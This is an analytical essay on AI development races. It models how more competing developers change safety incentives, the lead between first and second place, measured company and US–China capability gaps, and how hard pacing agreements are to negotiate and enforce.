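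Language models may also follow such a game poorly. Pham and colleagues tested another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and found that it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. Small changes in wording could also have large effects. When the instructions described a company's executive as risk-tolerant rather than risk-averse, Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

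Role-playing exercises involve more players but less experimental control. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes Intelligence Rising, a game in which participants act as government leaders and company executives. Its developers report that the game's tech firms generally start to race, and that they stress safety to governments while often giving it a lower priority internally. This matches what the models predict for several competing firms, but the developers observed games without comparing groups of different sizes. No experiment has yet shown that people spend less on safety because they have more rivals.

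### Entrants that stop being rivals

The models also treat every entrant as a rival until the end. Gan, for example, fixes each lab's research share for the whole race, so none can give up. Economists have long known that laggards in patent races may drop out. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Drew Fudenberg, Richard Gilbert, Joseph Stiglitz and Jean Tirole considered two firms that can see each other's progress. If progress is predictable, a firm that is even slightly behind knows that the leader can match any extra effort and still finish first. Further spending would be wasted, so the laggard drops out, and the leader can slow down. The laggard stays in only if it has some way to jump ahead, such as a lucky discovery or progress that the leader cannot see.

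If laggards drop out, fewer companies put pressure on the leader than entered the race. In the basic race model, companies far behind also add no pressure when capabilities are public, because the leader's level of safety then depends only on its lead over the runner-up. In that model, a field of ten with eight far behind is no more dangerous than a field of two with the same gap between first and second.

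AI developers that fall behind do not seem to give up so easily. Meta, for example, has spent heavily to catch up. Unlike the loser of a patent race, a company in third or fourth place can still earn billions from customers, and it can use published models to start again from close to the front. The clearest sign of retreat is that xAI leased its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic, although xAI has continued to build its own models.

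A developer that falls behind but stays in the race may be the least careful one. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, weaker teams choose less safety when each team knows only its own capability. Players who were behind in the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han also tended to choose less safety. This does little harm in the Armstrong model, because a weak team seldom wins and only the winner's AI ever runs. But a real company that is a few months behind still trains and releases powerful systems, so its lack of care matters even if it has no chance of finishing first.

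## How more rivals change the gap between first and second

A contender's lead is how long it has a given capability before anyone else does. If the lead is too short for the leader to do anything decisive, the finish is a near-tie. A leader with a rival close behind has less room to slow down for safety, while a long lead might let one company or country dictate terms to the rest.

The gap between first and second is usually smaller in a race among many contenders than in a race between two. How much smaller depends on why some contenders are faster than others and whether those behind can copy the leader.

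### The expected gap

Let F(t) be the probability that a given contender has arrived by time t. If n equally strong contenders work independently, the probability that exactly one of them has arrived by time t is

nF(t)(1 − F(t))ⁿ⁻¹

The gap between first and second is the time during which exactly one contender has arrived. The expected gap is therefore the probability that exactly one contender has arrived by a given time, added up over all times.

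In the simplest case, a contender that has not yet succeeded has the same chance of succeeding each month, however long it has been trying. Arrival times then follow an exponential distribution. If each contender would take m months on average, the first of n arrives after m/n months on average. The other n − 1 are then in the same position as at the start, because past effort doesn't count, so

expected gap = m/(n − 1)

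If n contenders each take m months on average, the chance that the second arrives within d months of the first is 1 − e^(−(n − 1)d/m). When m is 24, the chance of a gap of three months or less is 12 percent for two contenders and 39 percent for five.

This treats development as a lottery, which may suit a capability that depends on one unpredictable discovery. If progress comes from steady work, arrival times cluster around an expected date, and a normal distribution (the bell curve) with standard deviation σ describes them better. The expected gap between first and second is then 2σ/√π, or about 1.13σ, for two contenders, 0.67σ for five and 0.54σ for ten. It shrinks slowly because the first of ten is likely to be unusually early, and few of the others will be nearly as early.

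| Contenders | Exponential, mean 24 months: expected gap | Chance of a gap under 3 months | Normal, σ = 6 months: expected gap | Chance of a gap under 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 months | 12% | 6.8 months | 28% |
| 3 | 12 months | 22% | 5.1 months | 38% |
| 5 | 6 months | 39% | 4.0 months | 48% |
| 10 | 2.7 months | 68% | 3.2 months | 57% |

The inputs are only illustrative. Going from two contenders to ten cuts the expected gap between first and second by almost nine-tenths in the exponential case, but by only about half in the normal case.

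The exponential figures also depend on each newcomer bringing its own chips and staff. If five contenders instead divided the resources that two had before, and each were proportionally slower, each would take 60 months on average. The first would still arrive after 12 months, as it would with two, but the expected gap would be 15 months and the chance of a gap under three months would be 18 percent. That chance would not exceed 22 percent however many contenders shared the same resources. Breaking up a country's AI companies would therefore raise the chance of a near-tie less than adding new companies with new money would.

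### Entrants that leave the gap wide

Weak entrants do little to narrow the gap. In the exponential case, if three contenders that average 120 months join two that average 24, the chance of a gap under three months rises from 12 to 20 percent. Adding one full-strength entrant instead would raise it to 22 percent. Luck matters less in the normal case. With σ at six months, a contender expected to finish two years after a leader has about one chance in 400 of beating that leader.

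The wartime race for the atomic bomb had several such entrants. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) reports that all five major powers of the Second World War tried to build one. Japan had about 100 researchers, and in 1943 the Soviet Union had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff. The American programme employed a thousandth of the US population at its peak, and it spent more than a hundred times as much in its last three years as in its first three. Although there were five contenders, the United States finished four years ahead of the next.

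Extra contenders can even make a long lead more likely. Suppose that each contender has a 5 percent chance of a breakthrough that brings it to the finish two years early, and that all the others arrive within a few weeks of each other. A long lead then occurs only if exactly one contender has the breakthrough, and the probability of that is 10 percent with two contenders, 20 percent with five and 32 percent with ten. It starts to fall only above twenty, when two early arrivals become likely. Whether more developers mean a closer finish in AI therefore depends partly on whether a single discovery could put one of them years ahead, a possibility that the models predicting near-ties exclude.

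### How sharing and copying close the gap

Contenders' arrival times also depend on things they have in common. AI companies buy chips from the same few suppliers, read the same published research and hire from one another. Anything that speeds up or delays all of them equally doesn't change the gap. If arrival times are normally distributed and a fraction ρ of their variance is common to everyone, the expected gap is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.77, the expected gap between two contenders is the same as between the first two of ten independent ones.

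In nuclear physics, for example, only two people had thought of a neutron chain reaction in the six years before 1939, by Ord's account. The news of fission, which became public that January, supplied a fact that other physicists had been missing, and within about a week Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer had each independently seen the possibility.

Copying works differently, because it can begin only once there is something to copy. If a laggard can reproduce the leader's achievement in c months, the gap is never longer than c. In the exponential case, an expected gap of g months becomes

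g(1 − e^(−c/g))

If copying takes six months, long leads disappear. The expected gap falls from 24 months to 5.3 for two contenders and from 6 months to 3.8 for five, which removes most of the difference between the two cases. The chance of a gap under three months stays at 12 percent for two contenders and 39 percent for five, because copying takes too long to affect gaps that short.

*Are you really in a race?*, an essay on mistaken fears of falling behind in the nuclear age, attributes the Soviet catch-up after the war to "immense espionage" against the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. American officials had estimated that the Soviet Union would need a decade to catch up. Ord adds that uranium captured in Germany allowed the first Soviet plutonium reactor to start about a year sooner.

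In AI, the main dispute is about distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. American companies accuse Chinese ones of relying on it. 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a Chinese commentary, describes a campaign against distillation by Anthropic, OpenAI and three US security agencies in autumn 2026. Moonshot attributes the gains of its Kimi K3 to original changes in the model's architecture. 佘 argues that distillation can help a follower catch up but cannot put it ahead, and notes that Moonshot released a better model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, even after Anthropic had strengthened its defences. This is some evidence that Moonshot does not depend entirely on copying, but it does not show how long the lag would have been without any copying.

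### Arrival dates in the Cold War

| Capability | First | Second | Gap | Later states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb, first test | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months | Britain 1952, France 1960, China 1964 |
| Hydrogen bomb, first two-stage test | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 37 months | Britain 1957, China 1967, France 1968 |
| Intercontinental missile, first successful test | Soviet Union, August 1957 | United States, November 1958 | 15 months | China 1971 or 1980 |

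The gap between the first American and Soviet hydrogen bombs depends on what counts as a hydrogen bomb. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a layered bomb that drew only part of its energy from fusion. If that counts, the gap shrinks to nine months. The American device of 1952 was also far too heavy to use as a weapon. The Soviet Union was the first to drop a two-stage bomb from an aircraft, six months before the United States, although the Americans had stockpiled two-stage bombs since 1954.

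The missile dates are also less certain than they look. *Are you really in a race?* dates the Soviet test to August 26, 1957, the day the Soviet government announced it, but the flight took place five days earlier. China flew its first intercontinental missile over a shortened range in 1971 and over its full range only in 1980.

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile 15 months before the United States, but then chose not to build a large force at once. The American government misjudged both who had more missiles and by how much. In 1958, the US Air Force and the Central Intelligence Agency expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred by 1961 at the latest. As *Are you really in a race?* recounts, a new estimate in 1961 put the number at four, when the United States had about forty.

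Three cases are too few to estimate how the number of contenders affects the gap. They show that a race with two dominant contenders can produce leads of one to four years. They also suggest that help from others matters more than the number of contenders. Britain had a much smaller economy than the Soviet Union, but its scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project, and it tested a fission bomb only three years after the Soviet Union did.

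### Leads between AI companies

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of more than 50 standard tests into a single score for each AI model. Epoch AI used it to measure how long each leading model stayed on top. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. No later model had led for 100 days by June 2026, and the median lead was about seven weeks.

Those figures understate how long companies lead, because a company often overtakes itself. GPT-5 lost first place after 61 days to OpenAI's own GPT-5 Pro. In Epoch's data, no other company's model scored higher than GPT-5 until Google released Gemini 3 Pro, 103 days after GPT-5's release. OpenAI's o1 had led for 98 days in 2024 and 2025 before a Google model passed it. The lead between companies therefore fell from almost a year to a little over three months as more companies entered, and then stayed about the same for a while.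 More rivals may have caused the fall, but companies also began to release models more often, and techniques spread quickly between them.

By June 2026 the field had many contenders, but only OpenAI and Anthropic were nearly tied for first. OpenAI's best model scored 161.3 and Anthropic's 161.0, a difference well within the margin of error. Google's scored 155.1, Meta's 154.6, Alibaba's 153.2 and Z.ai's 152.7. Epoch AI found that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the two leaders were about a week apart, Google and Meta were five to six months behind them, and the two Chinese companies, Alibaba and Z.ai, were about seven months behind.

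The leaders have since changed places several times. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record of 169. That record may differ from Lee's 166 because Epoch periodically recalculates the index. Five points is about four months of progress at the usual rate, but about a week later Epoch reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Claude Fable 5.2.

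The four-month figure is the score gap divided by the rate of progress, so it measures how far ahead the leader was in capability at a given moment. The lead itself lasted one week, until a rival matched the score. OpenAI must have had its own model nearly ready when Fable 5.2 came out, so the five-point gap was a poor guide to how long Anthropic would stay ahead.

### The lag of Chinese and open-weight models

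The gap between countries is longer than the gap between the leading companies. For each day from 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch AI measured how long it had been since an American model first beat that day's best Chinese model, counting scores within one point as equal. The lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14.

Open-weight models, which include most of the leading Chinese ones, seem to be closer. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) put their average lag at four months between January and May 2026, up from three in an earlier analysis. They also give the gap as eight points, which would be almost seven months at 14 points a year, so the lag depends heavily on the method. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains why. Companies release models every few weeks or months, so there is rarely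 an earlier American model with exactly the same score. An analyst who picks the next model above or below will overstate or understate the lag. Fitting a smooth line to each country's scores avoids this, but it also smooths over real jumps.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a longer lag. Its tests in April 2026 placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

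Kimi K3 then arrived in July and beat leading American models in some coding tests. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted it with earlier estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. Analysts in Shen's *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026) talked of a gap of "weeks". The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated a lag of at least four months, and probably six, because K3 had likely done better on benchmarks than it would in practice.

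| Comparison | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models behind American ones (Epoch AI) | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones (Edwards and Emberson) | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro behind the American frontier (CAISI) | April 2026 | 8 months |
| Kimi K3 behind the best closed models (thezvi) | July 2026 | At least 4 months, probably 6 |

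The latest figures are for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot announced in October. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on a different index, run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The article also cites the firm's view that releasing K3.1 Pro as an open-weight model would cut the gap between the best open and closed models from 12 points to 3. By December 4, after Anthropic and OpenAI had released new models, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on that index. EconoTimes also reports that K3.1 Pro took 93 days to reach the level of an American closed model, but that figure covers a single model and doesn't measure how far K3.1 Pro trails the leading ones.

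A lag measured just after a Chinese release will therefore look much shorter than one measured just after an American release. Averages over several months are a better guide, and those from 2026 mostly fall between four and eight months. Other comparisons use test scores instead of time. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's *AI Index Report* put the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. Even a small difference in test scores can take months to close.

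### What public scores leave out

Companies often use their best models internally before releasing them, and they never release some of them. Public indexes do not score these unreleased models. Linford (2026), in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, describes how a research system built on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a 2008 quantum-computing conjecture by the third day of its work.

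Secrecy of this kind distorts the measured lead only if companies hold their models back for different lengths of time. If American companies waited three months to release a model and Chinese companies waited one, a measured American lead of four months would mean a true lead of six. Chinese companies that compete for users by releasing quickly may therefore appear closer to the leaders than they are. No outsider knows how long each company waits, so the size of this error is unknown.

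The ranking of the contenders also depends on which skill is measured. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 in mathematics but trailed it in software engineering. In late November, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their test of economically valuable work but judged it poor at software engineering. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by British and American government institutes, found that K3 was well below the frontier at cyber tasks. The Decoder reported that the British institute had earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. A country could be close to the front on average and still be far behind in the one skill that decides a conflict.

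Models with similar benchmark scores may also differ widely in practical work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to people. In October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first at 65 percent. When Epoch tested their successors in November, Fable 5.2 was 17 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two were about level on the index. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested in that round met the standard for an employee. The tasks come from a single organisation, so the 17-point gap may not carry over to other work, but a near-tie on the index is still weak evidence that two models are about equally useful.

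### What counts as a near-tie

The calculations above used three months as a convenient cut-off for a near-tie, but no fixed number of months can define one. A lead is a near-tie if it is shorter than the time the leader needs to do something decisive. The United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb for 49 months and did not use it to stop the Soviet programme. It may have lacked the means for part of that time, since it had only about ten bombs in mid-1946, and it may have lacked the will for the rest. If the limit was means, even a lead of a few years can be a near-tie.

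Faster progress makes each month of lead worth more. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In November 2026, METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a developer that is L months ahead has a time horizon 2^(L/3.6) times as long as its rival's. That is a factor of 1.2 for a one-month lead, 2.2 for four months, 3.8 for seven and 10 for a year. If the leader's model can handle a task that takes a person 24 hours, a rival four months behind can handle a task of about 11 hours, and a rival seven months behind can handle one of about six. Thezvi makes the same point in writing that Kimi K3 had a shorter lag than earlier Chinese models, "but the months are denser now".

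In 2025, METR had estimated that the doubling time was about seven months. At that rate, an advantage of 2.2 to one would have required a lead of almost eight months instead of four. Halving the doubling time therefore roughly offsets halving the lead. In the exponential case, adding a third contender halves the expected lead, so if one arrived while progress was speeding up this much, the expected advantage in capability would stay about the same.

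The same applies if AI systems begin to speed up the development of their successors. A developer following the same path as its rival four months later would stay four months behind, but each month would bring more progress, so the gap between what their systems could do would grow.

Finding and exploiting weaknesses in a rival's computers is mostly software work, so a lead of a few months might be enough to gain a large advantage there. Building weapons, factories or data centres still takes years, and a longer time horizon does not by itself speed that up. Anthropic and OpenAI are currently nearly tied for either purpose. The American lead over China might be long enough to gain an advantage in hacking, but it is far too short for building weapons, factories or data centres.

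## Why agreements get harder, or not, as parties are added

Developers that are nearly tied might all be safer if they agreed to pace AI development, which means holding it below its possible speed so that safety work can keep up. Each additional party could make such an agreement harder to negotiate and more rewarding to break. It could also make breaches harder to trace and give others more reason to stay outside. The strength of these effects depends on how much a party can gain by cheating, how soon the others notice, and how much danger they all share.

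### Negotiating with more parties

Among n parties there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so two parties form one pair and six form 15. Counting pairs overstates the difficulty when everyone negotiates over a single text, because six parties then need one rule they can all accept rather than 15 separate bargains. But each added party can still refuse. If each party independently has a 10 percent chance of rejecting a text, the chance that all accept it is 81 percent with two parties and 53 percent with six.

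Negotiators can also leave minor parties out. Climate talks under the United Nations include every member state, even those with tiny emissions. According to VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions*, negotiating with only the twenty or so largest emitters would help, and emissions would fall even if those talks broke up into two or three competing treaties. Frontier AI has fewer parties than that. But an AI developer left out of an agreement could use published models to catch up with members that had slowed down, whereas a country with tiny emissions today will probably not be a large emitter in two years.

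### The threat of retaliation

No court can force a government to keep a treaty, so the parties have to enforce it themselves. The simplest way is to threaten to race forever if anyone cheats. Game theorists call this a grim trigger.

Suppose that n developers earn a joint profit of 1 in each period if they all hold back, and divide it equally. A developer that cheats takes the whole joint profit for one period. The others then find out, and from the next period on everyone races and earns nothing. Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of 1 received a period from now. A developer that keeps to the agreement earns

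1/n + δ/n + δ²/n + … = 1/(n(1 − δ))

Cheating earns 1. Keeping to the agreement is at least as good if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

The threshold is 0.5 for two parties and 0.8 for five. With more parties, each gets a smaller share of the joint profit, so each is more tempted to take the whole profit.

A period here is the time the others take to discover a breach and respond. If a developer values income a year from now 10 percent less than income today, the threshold translates into the longest time a breach can go unpunished before cheating becomes profitable.

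| Parties | Pairs | Discount factor needed | Longest time a breach can go unpunished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 6.6 years |
| 3 | 3 | 0.67 | 3.8 years |
| 5 | 10 | 0.80 | 2.1 years |
| 6 | 15 | 0.83 | 1.7 years |
| 10 | 45 | 0.90 | 1.0 year |

The threshold rises with n only because a developer that cheats is assumed to take everything. If cheating doubled its income instead, the threshold would be 0.5 for any number of parties. An AI company that secretly raced for a few months would win some of its rivals' customers, but it would not have the data centres to serve them all. The true threshold therefore probably rises more slowly than in the table.

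The calculation is also too optimistic because it assumes that the race goes on and the others can still retaliate. If a few months of cheating brought a decisive lead, the others would have no means of retaliating, and no amount of patience would make the agreement hold.

Permanent racing also hurts the parties that carry out the threat. After a breach they may prefer to forgive the cheat and resume cooperation, and a cheat that expects this has little to fear. Barrett (1998) argues in *A Theory of International Cooperation* that this problem grows with the number of parties, because the others lose more in total when they give up their own cooperation to punish one of them. As a result, a threat that two governments would carry out may not be believable when twenty governments make it.

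### Tracing a breach

If two parties have agreed to slow down and one of them sees signs of a secret training run, it knows who is responsible. In a six-party agreement, a party that sees the same signs has five suspects, and resuming the race would punish all five, although four may have done nothing wrong.

False alarms also become more common. If inspectors have a 2 percent chance each year of wrongly accusing any given party, the annual chance of at least one false accusation is 4 percent with two parties and 11 percent with six. Under a grim trigger, a single false alarm ends the agreement, so it would last about 25 years on average with two honest parties but less than nine with six. More forgiving punishments would make the agreement last longer, but would also make cheating more attractive.

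How much work inspection takes depends on how the parties organise it. Six parties that all inspect one another need 30 inspection arrangements, compared with two for a pair, but a common inspectorate for the six needs only six. Large data centres are hard to hide and have known owners, so inspectors who can visit them may trace a breach even when there are many parties.

However, knowing what each rival is doing can also intensify competition. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1998) ran experimental markets in which each seller chose how much to produce. Some sellers saw every rival's output and profit, while others saw only totals and averages. Those who saw each rival's results competed significantly harder. They were probably copying the seller who earned the most, who is usually the one producing the most when everyone sells at the same price. AI developers that can see a rival gaining from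 speed may likewise copy the rival instead of punishing it.

Even when the others know who broke an agreement, the breach is dangerous if they have no time to respond. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how much time they would have during a pause between two countries, where one is six months behind. The follower initially gets about four-fifths of its progress from knowledge spreading from the leader, and this help fades as the gap closes. It would therefore need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so the longer the pause had lasted, the faster a secret advance would be. By the 24th month, catching up would take only 5.7 months.

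A shorter warning time requires more monitoring. In Gan's example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which happens in the 19th month of the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring would keep the agreement going until the 32nd month, while doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start. These dates depend on invented inputs, but the growing need for monitoring matters for any long pause.

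More contenders usually means smaller gaps between them, so a race among many would tend to leave less time to respond. If a follower six months behind has as much computing power as the leader, it can catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

### Who stays outside

A holdout is a contender that stays outside an agreement the others have joined. It may benefit from the members' restraint without restraining itself. In the 1970s the economist Thomas Schelling drew attention to the smallest coalition whose members gain by restraining themselves even if no one else does. Barrett uses payoffs that make the size of this coalition easy to calculate.

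Suppose that when a country holds back, it makes a sacrifice of 1 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 0.3. If z countries hold back, each of them gets 0.3z − 1, and each of the others gets 0.3z. A country that holds back alone loses 0.7. If three hold back, each loses 0.1; if four do, each gains 0.2. The smallest coalition whose members gain therefore has four countries. In general, its size is the first whole number above the sacrifice divided by the benefit.

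Four is also the largest number of members a stable treaty can have. If one member left, the other three would lose by continuing, so they would stop, and the country that left would get nothing instead of 0.2. A fifth country has no reason to join, because it would get 0.5 as a member and already gets 1.2 as an outsider. With ten countries in all, the treaty therefore has four members and produces a total gain of 8, compared with 20 under full cooperation.

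The size of the stable treaty depends on costs and benefits, not on how many countries exist. All ten countries would stay in only if the benefit were so small that nine could not gain without the tenth. At a benefit of 0.105, for example, all ten would cooperate, but the total gain would be only 0.5. Barrett concludes that treaties among nearly 200 countries can be self-enforcing only when the gains from cooperation are small, and that for some problems even three countries are too many. He had reached a similarly pessimistic result with two other models in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994).

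The problem remains when countries can choose how much they do, not just whether to take part. In one such example, from the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), ten countries earn 3,800 each without a treaty. If two of them form one, they earn 4,000 each, while the other eight earn 4,600 each. A third country can join without losing anything. A fourth would earn 5,600 inside the treaty and 6,200 outside, so membership stops at three. The treaty achieves about 12 percent of the gain from full cooperation.

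There are ways around these results. *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021) shows that a coalition can become large, and grow over time, if its members cooperate only partially. Negotiators may then have to choose between a demanding treaty with few members and a weaker one with many. Nearly every country has joined the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, which, Barrett notes, restricts trade with non-members. A coalition that controlled the supply of AI chips could put similar pressure on holdouts.

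A demanding treaty has a chance when it has few parties, though success isn't guaranteed. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* cites the four-country North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty as a success. An agreement between the United States and China would need only two parties.

Barrett's theory is about states, which nobody can compel to join an agreement or comply with it. The five main American developers answer to a single government, so they could count as one party to an international agreement if Washington were willing to regulate them. If it isn't, they would have to maintain restraint among themselves, and competition law may limit what they can agree to.

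### Two firms under a shared danger

The retaliation threshold does not account for the danger that racing creates for everyone, including the cheat. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models this danger with exactly two firms. Each firm chooses a speed of development between 0 and 1 at every moment, and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of safety research, rises at a constant speed g, slower than the capability of a firm racing at full speed. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. While it is above, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits.

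Until then, a firm's profit grows at a rate α times its own speed and shrinks at a rate β times its rival's speed, where α is larger than β. The main result is easiest to derive when the hazard is a constant λ everywhere above the threshold.

Suppose first that both firms are at the threshold and make the same choice. If they race, their profits grow at the rate α − β, but they face the hazard λ. If they pace, advancing only as fast as safety does, their profits grow at the slower rate g(α − β) without danger. Both prefer pacing if

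λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

Now suppose that a firm is ahead and expects its rival to race whatever happens. By slowing to the speed of safety it avoids the hazard for a while. But it gives up (1 − g)α of profit growth, and its rival's progress continues to hurt it. It will slow down anyway only if

λ > (1 − g)α

The second threshold is higher because a firm that slows down alone does not get the benefit of a slower rival. If α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1.

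| Hazard above the safety threshold | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Only racing |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above 1 | Only pacing |

Where the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh use an effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable. They illustrate the middle region with an effective hazard of 0.9. A firm that is slightly ahead can race at once, or pace until its rival catches up and then race. Against a rival that always races, its payoff is 0.345 from racing at once and 0.340 from pacing first, so it races. It would pace if it expected the rival to pace too after catching up. Both firms would be better off if both paced, but neither can bring that about alone.

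This differs from the prisoner's dilemma that people often use to describe an AI race. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the prisoner's dilemma version in order to reject it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by racing, whatever the other does. In the middle region, racing is best only if the rival races, so credible evidence that the rival will slow down can be enough to change a firm's choice.

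Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patience all favour pacing, but the firms must also start early enough. A leader already far above the safety threshold may prefer to race forever, because pacing would mean losing growth while still facing danger until safety caught up. The danger must be large before firms restrain themselves, because they count only their own lost profits. If time is measured in years, a hazard of 0.5 means a 39 percent chance of disaster within a year. Firms that cared about the harm to others would pace at lower levels of danger.

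### Why hidden capabilities make pacing harder

In the model so far, each firm sees the other's progress immediately, so a firm that cheats gains no head start. Fudenberg and Koh then add a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it, to reflect companies' internal use of unreleased models. They assume that a rival sees the capability only after the lag. A firm that cheats can then race in secret for the length of the lag, and it keeps the lead it has built when its rival finds out and starts racing too.

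If the hazard is too low for pacing even when everything is visible, pacing fails at any lag. If the effective hazard is at or above the upper threshold, pacing can survive any lag. In between, as long as the hazard never rises above the upper threshold, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. With the values above, a discount rate of 3 and a year as the unit of time, their formula gives a maximum lag of about seven months at a constant hazard of 0.9 and one month at 0.6. The exact figures mean little, but they show that a lag of a few months can decide whether pacing is possible. An outside evaluator with access to internal models, such as METR, could shorten the lag.

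*Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the same authors, supports quick monitoring for a related reason. In its model, a firm that stops cannot start again, and each firm would like the other to stop first. With fast monitoring, the remaining firm soon learns that its rival has stopped, and then stops too. Holding out therefore gains it very little, so neither firm has much reason to push the frontier further in the hope of being the last to stop.

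Openness can be risky when there is no agreement. Emery, Park and Trager (2022) find in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that two rivals may relax if they learn that they are far apart, but may cut safety if they learn that they are close. Overall, openness makes the race more dangerous only when a small advantage is very likely to decide the winner. Nearly tied developers may therefore need to agree on what they will do with the information before they share it.

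### What more than two firms would change

Fudenberg and Koh prove their results only for two firms, but extending their reasoning suggests that adding firms would not always make pacing harder. If each new rival's progress took a further β from a firm's profit growth, racing together would become less profitable, and the lower threshold would fall to (1 − g)(α − (n − 1)β). With α = 2, β = 0.5 and g = 0.5, the lower threshold would be 0.75 for two firms and 0.25 for four, while the upper threshold would stay at 1. Pacing would then be possible at lower levels of danger, but across a wider range of those levels the outcome would depend on what each firm expected of the others.

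Other changes would make pacing harder. A leader with one distant rival can hold back the frontier until that rival catches up. If several rivals were close behind, one would soon pass a leader that slowed down alone, so slowing down would add little safety. Every firm would also have to find pacing worthwhile and keep its hidden lead short. A single firm that discounted the future heavily or doubted the danger could restart the race.

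### What one developer achieves alone

Gan's three-lab model, described earlier, estimates what a single developer can achieve by slowing down without an agreement. In the baseline race, each lab's research share is 50 percent and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent.

| Research share of the restrained lab | Rivals' response | Catastrophe probability if one lab slows | If all three follow the same rule | Share of the common rule's benefit |
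|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

The first row uses the share that would maximise the labs' combined value. If only one of the three labs adopts it, that lab achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would. This is slightly less than a proportional one-third, even though its rivals slow down somewhat in response. The percentages depend on the assumed danger and the size of the prize, but voluntary restraint by one lab is a poor substitute for a rule that covers all three.

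When one lab slows down, whether its rivals slow down too depends on how many labs there are. If all the labs start at equal speeds and one slows slightly, the others also slow if the value of winning the prize, divided by the value each lab keeps whether or not it wins, is greater than N(N − 2), where N is the number of labs. This threshold is 0 for two labs, 3 for three and 8 for four. With two labs, a slowdown by one puts the other comfortably ahead, so extra speed is worth less to it. With more labs, the others still have one another to beat, so they speed up unless the prize is large. Restraint by one of two superpowers is therefore more likely to lead to restraint in return than restraint by one company in a crowded market.

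### Experiments with small and large groups

Experiments with paid participants have had mixed results on whether larger groups cooperate less. *Two are Few and Four are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2001) compared markets of two to five sellers under the same rules. The price fell as total output rose, so sellers could earn more if they all limited output, but each had an incentive to produce a little more. There was some collusion in markets with two sellers. Markets with three tended to reach the output that theory predicts when each seller pursues its own profit. Sellers in markets of four or five never colluded, and their total output was typically at or above that level.

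Later studies mostly found the same pattern. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* reviews several of them, including one in which output became more collusive as the number of sellers fell from six to four and from four to two. But these results come mainly from markets where the sellers could not communicate or punish one another.

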